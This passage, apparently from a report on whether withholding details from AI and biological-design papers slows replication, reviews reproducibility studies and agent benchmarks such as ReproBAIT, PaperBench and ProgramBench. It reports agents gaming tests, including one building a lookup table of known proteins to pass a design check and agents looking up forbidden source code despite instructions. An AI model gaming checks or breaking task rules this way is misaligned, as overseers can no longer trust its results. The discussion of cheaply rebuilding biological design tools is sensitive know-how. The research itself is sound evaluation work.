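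The final lead over DeepSeek, 50 points to 47, is also uncertain. The two groups tested their models with different settings for the randomness of answers. DeepSeek had trained its model on mathematics, programming and science, while the DAPO team trained only on 17,000 mathematics problems and reported only AIME scores. The DAPO team used half as many training steps, but it's safer to say that it closed the gap on this test than that it found a better method.

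In DeepSeek's report, GRPO did considerably better than PPO on a set of mathematics problems when one PPO setting was 0.95, the default in most public versions of the software. When DeepSeek changed that setting to 1.0, PPO nearly caught up. A group that knew only that DeepSeek had used GRPO might have thought the choice of algorithm was essential, when much of the difference came from this PPO setting.

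### Were these the details DeepSeek had left out?

The five changes repaired the DAPO team's version, but DeepSeek may have made different ones, and another team with different faults might have needed different repairs. DeepSeek added technical details during peer review. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the referees, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*) that the company "basically showed its hand". The revised report allows a partial comparison with the DAPO team's changes.

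| Setting | DAPO | DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers generated in each round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates to the model in each round | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| Longest answer allowed, in tokens | 20,480 | 32,768, later 65,536 for R1-Zero |
| Upper limit on increases in probability (ε) | 0.28 | 10, in the first stage of R1's training |
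| Penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model | None | A small one, with the earlier version replaced every 400 steps |

DeepSeek used these settings for its full-sized models, and it may have used others in the 32-billion-parameter experiment that the DAPO team was trying to match. Even so, the two groups seem to have divided up the work in the same way but set different limits.

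The upper limit on how far a token's probability can rise in one round is the clearest case. Both groups found the usual limit too restrictive, but DeepSeek raised it much more. With ε at 10, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.11 in one round. DeepSeek calls this setting crucial because too low a value stops the model from learning from many tokens, while too high a value can make training unstable. Since two groups made the same kind of change independently, the evidence for clip-higher is stronger than its 2-point gain in the DAPO table alone.

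DeepSeek also allowed much longer answers, so fewer would have been cut off. This used more computing power, but it may have avoided the problem that overlong filtering solved. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit for R1-Zero late in training, the model's accuracy jumped. Groups with less computing power would have had to find another way to handle long answers, even if they had known all of DeepSeek's settings.

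The missing details seem to have delayed the DAPO team, a well-equipped industrial group, by about two months at most, since it published its results on 17 March 2025. The team also released its code and training problems, so later groups could start from a working version. The missing details didn't delay anyone who only wanted a capable 32-billion-parameter model, because DeepSeek had already released its distilled one, which scored 72.6.

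The DAPO team also had an advantage that someone rebuilding a dangerous system might lack. It knew from DeepSeek's published score that a public model could reach 47, so when its own version reached only 30, it had good reason to look for faults in the training rather than give up on the method. It could then test each repair on questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues consider a reliable automatic check essential to this kind of training, and say that tasks without one, such as writing, remain an open challenge. If a dangerous capability can only be checked by a slow or risky experiment, a copier cannot train a model this way and would struggle to find out which settings are wrong.

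## Which missing details block replication in machine learning?

The DAPO team measured how much a few missing details lowered its score on one mathematics test. Finding out which kinds of detail matter in general requires rebuilding many different methods from their descriptions and counting the failures. Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, was the first to do this on a large scale.

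### Raff's 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported on his attempts to implement the new methods proposed in 255 papers from 1984 to 2017. He worked from the text and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing the method. He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5 per cent.

He was trying to reproduce papers independently rather than build functional equivalents, but he allowed some tolerance. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75 per cent of its claims. If a paper claimed a 700-fold speedup over an older method, 300-fold was close enough, because such figures depend heavily on how efficiently each programmer writes the code. If a paper ranked its method against others, about 90 per cent of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within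 10 per cent of the published ones.

He recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with success or failure. The table gives his counts for six of those ten and for code release, for which he found no association.

| Feature | Value | Papers reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings he needed to implement the method | One | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 | 90% |
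| | Four or five | 33 of 57 | 58% |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 | 19% |
| Hyperparameters | Given | 138 of 192 | 72% |
| | Partly given | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| | Not given | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Pseudocode | Almost as detailed as real code | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| | Mostly complete | 67 of 102 | 66% |
| | A terse list of steps | 23 of 57 | 40% |
| | None | 58 of 79 | 73% |
| Length of the program | Up to 500 lines | 82 of 103 | 80% |
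| | 500 to 1,500 lines | 50 of 88 | 57% |
| | More than 1,500 lines | 30 of 64 | 47% |
| Computer needed | Desktop | 135 of 213 | 63% |
| | Consumer graphics card | 24 of 29 | 83% |
| | Server | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| | Cluster | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Authors' response to his questions | Replied | 22 of 26 | 85% |
| | Did not reply | 1 of 24 | 4% |
| Authors' code | Released | 92 of 136 | 68% |
| | Not released | 70 of 119 | 59% |

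Raff measured readability by the number of readings, which had the strongest association with success. But this measure is partly circular. A reader who can't find a missing step will keep rereading the paper, so a high count may only show that something was missing.

Replication succeeded almost twice as often for papers that specified their hyperparameters as for papers that didn't. Raff counted a paper as specifying them if it gave either the final values or a range of values and the procedure for choosing among them. Knowing roughly where to search may therefore be nearly as useful as knowing the final values, though he didn't compare the two.

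Papers with no pseudocode were replicated slightly more often than papers with mostly complete pseudocode, and much more often than papers with a terse list of steps. Raff thinks authors who omit pseudocode explain the method well in some other way, whereas a terse list makes readers repeatedly look elsewhere in the paper for details. Half of the papers with terse lists took him six or more readings, compared with 28 per cent of the papers with no pseudocode. Deleting the pseudocode from a clearly written paper might therefore conceal very little.

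Mathematical rigour didn't make up for missing practical detail either. Raff reproduced 31 of 84 papers focused on theory, but 66 of 80 focused on experiments.

### Authors who answer and authors who don't

A reply from the authors to his questions predicted success better than any other feature. The difference between 85 per cent with a reply and 4 per cent without one suggests that authors often leave out something essential that they can supply in an email. An author who deliberately withholds a method would presumably not reply, or would reply without helping.

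But 4 per cent is much too low an estimate of how often readers can reproduce a paper without help. Raff wrote to authors about only 50 papers, presumably the ones that were giving him trouble. He reproduced 23 of those 50 and 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he didn't contact, so most of his successes came without help. Raff adds that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying, which would make the information in it look more valuable than it was.

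### Why released code seemed not to matter

The difference between papers with and without released code could easily be due to chance. If code release were unrelated to success, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in five (p = 0.213).

This is expected, since Raff never looked at the code. He tested whether authors who release their code also write papers that are easier to reproduce, and he found no clear sign that they do. His figures don't measure how much reading the code would have helped him.

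The whole study is also limited because Raff made every attempt himself, often to add a method to his own software library. For some well-known methods, he could consult lecture notes as well as the paper. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning and none of the six on Bayesian methods, but he warns against drawing conclusions from this because he isn't an expert in every field. He also failed with all ten papers that needed a cluster, perhaps more because he was working alone with the tools of the time than because of the papers themselves. Teams with more staff have since rebuilt much larger systems, including AlphaFold2.

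The features also overlap. A method that takes 2,000 lines of code is harder to describe clearly and has more settings to report, so the counts can't show how much each difficulty contributed. Raff also didn't record why each attempt failed. From memory, he listed ambiguous notation, omitted steps, equations whose derivatives he had to work out, and "minor" settings that made a big difference.

### How long reproduction took

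An author who withholds a method hopes to delay its reproduction, and counting successes and failures doesn't measure that delay. One of Raff's successful reproductions took four and a half years of intermittent work. He suggested that researchers should study how long it takes to reproduce a paper, and gave as an example the attempts then under way to copy GPT-2.

Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, used his own records to measure how long his replications took. He got the starting dates from the software where he kept his papers, and the finishing dates from the public history of his code. He could date 90 of the 162 successful replications. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, because some papers took years.

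Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live. For patients still alive when a study ends, they know only a minimum survival time, but leaving these patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Raff used the same method to study how long it takes to reproduce a paper, treating the papers he never reproduced like the surviving patients. Leaving those papers out would make reproduction look faster than it is. Half of the successes with known times took 53.5 days or less, but if the other successes took about as long, fewer than a third of all 255 attempts had succeeded by then.

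Raff used a standard model in which the hazard, here the chance per day of reproducing a paper that has resisted so far, is

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

The baseline λ₀(t) is the same for every paper, each x is a feature of the paper, and exp(β) is the factor by which that feature multiplies the hazard. The multiplier was 4.46 for papers that took one reading and 0.27 for papers that took six or more. Suppose an ordinary paper has a constant 1 per cent chance of being replicated each day, so that it takes 100 days on average. The average would then be 22 days for a paper that took one reading and 370 days for one that took six or more.

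A terse list of steps roughly halved the hazard (a multiplier of 0.52), while having no pseudocode roughly doubled it (1.97). Reporting hyperparameters had little effect in this model. The multiplier was 1.03 for papers that gave them and 0.87 for papers that didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. But a more flexible model ranked hyperparameters among the important features.

Raff also seemed to replicate papers faster when their code had been released, with a multiplier of 1.52, though this too could be chance. He hadn't read the code, and he suspects the reason was psychological. The release may have made him more confident that the result was real, so he tried harder. If so, the code served as an existence proof, like the announcements discussed earlier.

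These times are rough. They are calendar days, including any weeks when Raff was busy with something else. He didn't know how long he had spent on the failures, so he assigned each of them the mean of 218.8 days. The results were similar when he used the median instead.

### What happens when readers can use the code

Odd Erik Gundersen, whose levels of disclosure appear near the start of this report, later led a replication study in which the team could use whatever the original authors had released. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected the ten most-cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the 30 because they couldn't get the data or the hardware. They spent at most 40 hours trying to replicate each of the other 22, and didn't contact the original authors.

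| What the authors had shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The team reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86 per cent), compared with five of the 15 that shared only data (33 per cent). This is a generous standard, since one matching experiment out of many was enough. The sample is also small, and if sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

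The team ran out of time, or could see that it would, on 12 of the 22 papers. With a few more weeks, it might have reproduced many of the papers without code, since half of the successful reproductions that Raff dated took him more than 53 days. The study therefore shows that having the code often determines whether a paper can be reproduced within a working week, but not that papers without code are impossible to reproduce.

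Gundersen and colleagues succeeded even with code that was incomplete, poorly documented, or of an uncertain version. But they failed with both papers that came with only a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. This suggests that code helped mainly because the researchers could read it to answer questions that the prose left open.

Poor descriptions of the data hindered replication more than poor code did. The team couldn't reproduce any of the five papers whose dataset differed from the version it found online, or any of the four that didn't explain how they split the data into training and test sets. By contrast, it reproduced four of the six papers that left out hyperparameters or other experimental settings.

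That last result seems to contradict Raff's 2019 figures, but six papers are too few to overturn a pattern found in 255. The two results may also be compatible, since a reader with the right data can try different settings until the result matches the published score, which may be impossible with the wrong data.

More recent studies have examined what papers disclose without rebuilding the methods. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. Another 27 per cent of the 2024 papers had open data but no open code. Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64 per cent of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28 per cent ten years earlier. The 2024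 estimate (0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33) relies on Gundersen's success rates for papers with both code and data and for papers with data only, which come from attempts to reproduce 22 papers.

Reporting is worse in some specialities. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers on programs that predict where other software will contain faults. They judged that almost half gave too little information for a reader to reproduce the work easily, though they didn't try to reproduce it themselves.

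### Small omissions in reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured the effect of individual details most thoroughly in reinforcement learning. The main experiments, from 2017 to 2020, used small networks to control simulated robots. Their scores don't indicate what current systems can do, but the experiments show how a correct description can still lead to a bad result.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) compared three public versions of one algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), using the same hyperparameters and averaging five runs of each. The comparison included two simulated tasks, HalfCheetah (a running animal) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), where higher scores are better.

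| Version of TRPO | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors' code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab, a research library | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI's Baselines library | 205 | 2,828 |

On HalfCheetah, the original code scored more than nine times as high as OpenAI's version. The two versions differed in choices that publications often leave out, such as how to train a second network that predicts future rewards. Testing OpenAI's version on Hopper would not have revealed the problem, because it did at least as well as the original there.

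The stated settings matter too. Henderson and colleagues also tested PPO, which succeeded TRPO and which DeepSeek later compared with its own algorithm. PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah when the network that chooses actions had two layers of 64 units, but −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. The researchers suggest that a larger network may need other settings changed. A reader who happened to choose the larger network would probably have blamed the algorithm, the same false failure as in the earlier worked example.

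Random variation between runs made such mistakes harder to find. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times with identical settings, changing only the random numbers, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed so much that, by a statistical test, they appeared to come from different methods. A reader who reimplements a method and gets a lower average than the published one may have missed a detail or may have been unlucky.

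In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of PPO's advantage over TRPO. They found nine features in OpenAI's code that the PPO paper barely described or didn't mention. One divides the rewards by a running measure of their spread, another sets the network's initial weights in a particular pattern, and a third cuts off extreme inputs. The researchers then tested both algorithms with and without features of this kind.

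| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the extra features | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with them | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the full version of PPO beat plain TRPO by 501 points. The core of PPO alone scored 56 points less than plain TRPO, so a reader who built only the core might well have concluded that PPO was no improvement. The core accounted for 99 of the 470 points that full PPO gained over plain TRPO on Hopper, and 88 of the 220 it gained on Humanoid. TRPO with PPO's extra features also beat full PPO on Humanoid.

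Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping, the limit on changes in probability that GRPO later used, from PPO and chose the best combination of the other features. This version beat PPO with clipping alone on all three robots, even though researchers had widely credited PPO's success to clipping. As with AlphaFold2's equivariant component, readers most needed a different feature from the one that had attracted attention.

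Finding such features by trial and error takes a lot of computing power. Nine on-or-off features have 512 combinations, and each combination needs several runs because results vary by chance. Engstrom and colleagues had only enough computing power to test all 16 combinations of four features. They also had the code, so they knew which features to test.

Those nine were only part of the list. Researchers had found it challenging to reproduce PPO's published results, according to the abstract of ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), though the post opens with a master's student who finds the PPO paper straightforward and soon has the algorithm balancing a pole on a cart. One reader's notes on the post list 13 general details and nine more for tasks like controlling a robot, so somebody repeating the robot experiments would have 22 to check.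 Many of them probably make little difference, but a reader can't tell which without testing.

Some details matter even though few people would think to report them. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes more than 250,000 experiments on design choices in on-policy algorithms. Performance depended surprisingly strongly on the distribution of a robot's actions before it had learned anything.

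Similar problems arose when researchers applied PPO to language models. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) went through the code that OpenAI released with a 2019 paper on training language models from human feedback, and found important details that people often overlook. Most of the DAPO team's five changes were also details of this kind.

### Ranking the omissions

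The table ranks omissions by how much these studies found they hindered replication. The order is approximate because the studies used different papers and standards of success.

| What is missing | What the studies showed | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to readers' questions | Raff reproduced 22 of 26 papers when the authors replied and 1 of 24 when they didn't | Authors can often supply what the paper lacks, but Raff probably asked only when he was stuck |
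| Code, with the unstated choices in it | Gundersen's team reproduced 33 per cent of papers without code and 86 per cent with it, in at most 40 hours each | Much of the cost is time, so a patient group would do better than 33 per cent |
| The exact data and how the authors divided it | Gundersen's team failed in all nine cases where the dataset didn't match or the paper didn't explain the division | The cost is smaller for a functional equivalent, as the Brown students' substitute for WebText suggests |
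| Hyperparameters | Raff reproduced 38 per cent of papers without them and 72 per cent with them, but Gundersen's team reproduced four of six without them | The cost is low when trials are cheap and there is a score to aim for, and high when wrong settings make the method fail completely |
| Pseudocode | Raff reproduced 73 per cent of papers without any | Clear prose can replace it |
| Random seeds, which fix the random numbers in a run | Gundersen's team reproduced all four papers whose code didn't specify them | Readers can average over several runs, though the team noticed missing seeds only where it had the code, which itself made success likelier |

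The ranking doesn't include a complete lack of data, because Gundersen and colleagues didn't attempt papers that relied on closed data. Collecting that data again would have been impractical.

Nearly all of these figures concern papers whose authors wanted readers to understand their work. They left details out because of page limits, oversight or a wrong guess about what mattered. None of the studies concerned a method withheld for fear of misuse. An author who removes details on purpose can choose the ones whose absence most hinders replication, delete every hint of them from the text and ignore emails. Deliberate omissions could therefore cause longer delays than these studies suggest.

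A deliberate omission can be easier to repair than an accidental one. If a paper states that it leaves out the learning rate for safety reasons, readers know to search for a learning rate. The PPO paper gave no such warning about its missing features. To withhold a method effectively, an author also has to know which details matter. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that researchers often can't tell, since vague descriptions prevented the team from replicating some papers but not others. An author who believed that clipping explained PPO's performance might have withheld the clipping rule and published the rest, and a skilled reader could then have matched much of that performance without it.

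## Can coding agents fill in what a paper leaves out?

The reproductions that Raff could date took him a median of 53.5 days. A coding agent can write a version of a method, train it and correct it within a day, and its operator can run many copies at once. Agents might therefore recover much of what a paper omits through trial and error. Muthupandiyan and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed ReproBAIT to test this.

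### Rebuilding three biological design tools

Each agent received the training data, either the abstract or the full paper, and 12 hours on one graphics processor. It could install standard software packages but had no other internet access. The agents ran on four language models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two models whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each model made three attempts at each of three tools under each condition, for 72 attempts in all.

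The researchers define reproduction fidelity as a new tool's score as a percentage of the original tool's score. One of the originals, ProteinMPNN, proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein backbone shape. Its score is the share of positions where the proposed amino acid matches the one in the natural protein. ProteinMPNN scores 50.9 per cent, so an agent's tool that scored 43 per cent would have a fidelity of 84.5 per cent. Picking amino acids at random would score about 5 per cent, so even that would have a fidelity of about 10 per cent.

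| Tool | Average fidelity from the abstract | Average fidelity from the full paper | Official training code, run for the same 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 84.5% | 92.2% | 89% |
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | 100.9% | 99.8% | Not available |
| RFdiffusion3 | No clear reproduction | No clear reproduction | 0% |

With only the abstract of the ProteinMPNN paper, the agents came within five points of the official code. Having the full paper raised their scores by another 7.7 points on average. That gain probably isn't due to chance, because all four agents improved and the spread between attempts implies a standard error of about 2.8 points. Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 per cent with the paper. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think its tool was tuned more heavily for this particular score than the original, not that it was a better tool.

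The abstract names the type of network and reports that the tool recovered more than half of each sequence in tests. The instructions also told the agents that a peer-reviewed study had already succeeded. In terms of the layers in the earlier table, the agents knew the achievement, the measurement and the general approach, and they had the data.

The closed-source tool proposes new drug-like molecules and was scored on the share that are chemically valid. Its developers had reported 97.5 per cent, so even a perfect score would give an agent a fidelity of only 102.6 per cent. All four agents averaged between 99 and 102 per cent under both conditions, which leaves no room for the paper to make a difference. The researchers also tested only the tool's basic generator. The parts they left out, which improve molecules for a purpose and predict whether chemists could make them, are presumably harder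 to copy.

RFdiffusion3 generates new protein shapes. To score a shape, the researchers used other software to choose an amino-acid sequence for it and predict how that sequence would fold. The shape passed if the predicted fold closely matched it. The tools GPT-5.6 Sol built had fidelities of 90 to 105 per cent, but 86 to 98 per cent of their shapes were nearly identical to known proteins. The agent had built a lookup table of existing structures, which can pass this test but can't design anything new.

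Claude Opus 5 made more genuine attempts, and the best reached 60 per cent. But nearly all the shapes from that attempt consisted of helices, whereas 98 of 100 shapes from the real RFdiffusion3 also contained the flat sheets common in natural proteins. Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts. The official training code also scored zero after 12 hours, so the budget may have been too small for anyone to succeed, even if they had the missing details.

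On average, an attempt cost $13 for the molecule tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3, including the language model and the graphics processor.

### What the agents already had

ProteinMPNN's paper and code have been public since 2022, so the agents may have remembered details that the abstract left out. Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked for this by having another language model read the record of each attempt for signs of recall, and by measuring how much of the agents' code exactly matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens. The language model flagged 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, 4 of the 24 for RFdiffusion3 and 3 of the 24 for the closed tool. Most of these flags were for suggestive evidence, and only 7 were for clear evidence.

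Claude Opus 5's result is the hardest to interpret. It averaged 101 per cent on ProteinMPNN from the abstract alone, but the reading model flagged all three attempts, and 6.3 per cent of the code matched the original. GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts from the abstract averaged 82.1 per cent, with no flags and no matching code. That score is probably the better guide to how an agent would do with an unpublished method. It may still be too high, because the model could have learned about protein design from four years of later research that built on ProteinMPNN.

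The training data was an even larger advantage. The agents received the original ProteinMPNN data already processed, including the groupings the developers had used to keep similar proteins out of the test set. For RFdiffusion3, they also received the code and weights of a pretrained structure-prediction model. Gundersen's team had failed whenever its data differed from the original data or the paper didn't explain how to divide it, and the OpenFold team used millions of dollars' worth of computing to recreate data. ReproBAIT therefore measures how well agents replace missing text and code, but not how well they would replace missing data.

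Two of the three tools are public, and the researchers conceal the third one's name for commercial reasons, so none is a known case of a method being withheld for fear of misuse. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the task, a safeguard that would apply to such cases too. But one company's model refusing would only slightly hinder a misuser, because Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run, averaged 92 per cent on ProteinMPNN with the full paper.

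### Pseudocode, prose and mini-papers

ReproBAIT compared only two amounts of text. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) also varied the kind of description. It is based on a public competition in which entrants train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight high-end graphics processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three in a series of records with published code.

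In each of 19 tasks, an agent started with the code for one record and tried to match the next. It received no hint, or one or more of three descriptions of what the next record-holder had changed: pseudocode, an explanation in ordinary prose, and a mini-paper in the style of a scientific article. The researchers measured the fraction of the speedup that it recovered,

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

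The third record, for example, introduced Muon, a new procedure for adjusting the weights, and reduced the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An agent that got the time down to 28.8 minutes would have recovered 2.6 of the 6.5 minutes saved, or 40 per cent. An agent that made the program slower would have a negative score.

The table averages results over five ways of organizing the agent's search. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent on average.

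| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Prose | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Mini-paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

OpenAI's o3-mini recovered twice as much with pseudocode as with prose. This seems to conflict with Raff's finding that papers without pseudocode were no harder to reproduce. But Raff had to write each program from scratch, while these agents started with a working program, so the pseudocode was close to a list of edits to make.

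The mini-papers were supposed to include the pseudocode, so missing information can't explain why o3-mini did far worse with them than with the pseudocode alone. Zhao and colleagues suspect that o3-mini made poor use of long inputs. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, did best with all three hints. With only one, it generally did worse than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints and people checked them, but a published sample still wrongly describes an increase in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold.

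In another test, o3-mini had to build on its own earlier work instead of starting each task from the real record. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speedup, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. Someone rebuilding a withheld system is often in this position, because nobody supplies a correct version after each step.

These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and agents have since set records in the competition itself. *Aster* (2026) claims that its AI system for scientific discovery, also called Aster, cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 and was the third AI system to contribute a speedup. The paper lists gains of 0.9 to 1.6 per cent for the three. Aster had no description of the answer to follow. But it improved low-level GPU code rather than inventing a new training method, so its success doesn't show how well a current agent would reconstruct something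 like Muon.

Agents can also misjudge their own experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyzed 310 experiments from eight agent runs on the same competition. Of the results that the agents took for improvements, only 16 per cent beat the best result so far in that run, but 91 per cent became the basis for later experiments. The earlier worked example dealt with false failures, in which bad settings make a good idea look bad. False successes also waste trials, because agents go on to build on results that were not improvements.

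### Whole papers, with and without the authors' help

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had chosen for special presentation. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. With help from the papers' authors, *PaperBench* divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, each of which concerned writing the right code, running it or getting results that matched the paper. A language model judged whether each attempt met each requirement, and the attempt's score was the weighted share of requirements it met.

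The best agent in the main test, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, counting only the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent on the same three papers. Both models date from late 2024, so their scores are too old to indicate what the agents in ReproBAIT could do.

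The researchers' preparation of the papers is more lasting evidence. They gave each paper an addendum containing clarifications from its authors. Apparently, even papers that the conference had singled out, and whose authors were trying to be understood, weren't reliable enough to use alone. Raff had found that a reply from the authors was the best predictor of success, and in PaperBench every agent in effect got such a reply before it started. Anyone rebuilding a deliberately withheld method would have to work without one. Starace and colleagues didn't test agents without the addenda, so we can't tell how much the clarifications raised the scores.

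A more recent test, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), used papers as they were published. It asked agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference, given the paper and whatever had been released with it. All the necessary data was public. The best agent reproduced 41 per cent of the results when it had the code, data and weights, 27 per cent when the weights were missing and it had to train the model, and 15 per cent when no code had been released.

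The missing code may not explain the whole drop, because authors who don't release code may also write less clearly or choose harder subjects. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 14 of 34 papers with everything released and 4 of 33 without code, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so the rates are probably lower than the best current agents would achieve. People also do badly without code. Gundersen's team fully reproduced one of 15 such papers, although it tried to match all of a paper's experiments, not a single result.

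The most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of 400 attempts, including 38 of the 132 attempts without code. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method tended to compare a finished component with a figure in the paper before starting a full training run. Intermediate results, such as a detailed table of results for each component, therefore help a copier even when the code is withheld and the results contain no instructions, because they show which part of a failed reconstruction is wrong.

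### Copying a program by using it

Some developers withhold the code but let people use the tool, as DeepMind did when it first offered AlphaFold3 through a website. Outsiders can then learn what the tool does by trying it. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can work this way with conventional software. The agents were given 200 programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite, each with its user documentation but no source code. For each one, they had to write a new program that behaved the same way. They could run the original as often as they liked, but couldn't open the file to see how it worked or use the internet.

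The researchers compared the two with hidden tests, typically several hundred for each program. None of the nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95 per cent of the tests for six of the 200 programs. Those results are from May 2026, before the release of the strongest models in ReproBAIT.

Passing every test is a strict standard, and someone who needs only one function of a program could use a version that passes far fewer. But Yang and colleagues warn that even a single failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw. All the programs are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training. It is unclear how much this helped them, because when the researchers required a different programming language, to make remembered code less useful, two Claude models did worse but all three GPT models did better.

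The agents in ReproBAIT reproduced ProteinMPNN much more closely than Yang and colleagues' agents reproduced most programs, even though the ReproBAIT agents couldn't run the original. One reason may be that a conventional program does many separate things, and a programmer has to write each of them. A tool like ProteinMPNN learns most of its behaviour from data, so a fairly short program can reproduce it if the data is available. If so, withholding the code protects an AI tool less than it protects ordinary software. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored one function of each tool, while Yang and colleagues tested as much of each program as they could.

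Yang and colleagues also repeated the test with internet access, telling the agents not to cheat. A panel of language models judged that three of the four agents had cheated on 20 to 36 per cent of the programs, nearly always by looking up the source code. The panel's verdicts often differed, so these figures are rough. A withheld program has no public source code, but an agent with internet access would probably find and use any leaked fragment or partial reconstruction.

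### How far cheap attempts make up for missing text

Agents often stop long before they have used all their time and computing power. In RECLAIM, failed attempts used an average of 29 per cent of their budget. On the papers that needed the most computing, agents used 6 per cent of their budget and succeeded once in 48 attempts. When Starace and colleagues prevented their agent from finishing early and made it work step by step, o1's score rose from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0 to 16.1 per cent, perhaps because the new instructions suited OpenAI's models.

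News of a success is valuable to human researchers partly because it keeps them going through failures. An agent's operator can impose some of that persistence through software. The operator still has to decide that the project is worth paying for, but needs much less confidence to fund attempts at $19 each than to fund a laboratory.

Repeating the whole attempt also helps somewhat. In ReproBAIT, the best of an agent's three attempts at ProteinMPNN from the abstract had a fidelity of 88.7 per cent, averaged over the four agents, compared with 84.5 for a typical attempt. The two extra attempts cost about $38 and raised fidelity by roughly half as much as providing the full paper did. The operator could tell which attempt was best because the agents had validation data and the means to score their own tools. Without a reliable score, the operator would have to guess which of the three tools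 was best.

Further attempts would probably recover less, because repetition helps only when attempts vary, and some agents' attempts varied little. GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts from the abstract had fidelities of 79.5, 82.2 and 84.5 per cent. If later attempts were similar, the agent would very rarely reach 90 per cent, but it reached that level in two of its three attempts with the paper. A paper can lead an agent to a better design that it rarely finds by repeating its own approach.

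In the ProteinMPNN results, the paper helped the strongest agent about as much as the weakest, adding 8.5 points for Claude Opus 5 and 8.8 for Qwen3.8-2.4T. Whether those points matter depends on how good a tool the copier needs.

| Fidelity required on ProteinMPNN | Attempts that reached it from the abstract (of 12) | Attempts that reached it from the paper (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11 | 11 |
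| 80% | 8 | 10 |
| 90% | 3 | 7 |
| 100% | 2 | 3 |

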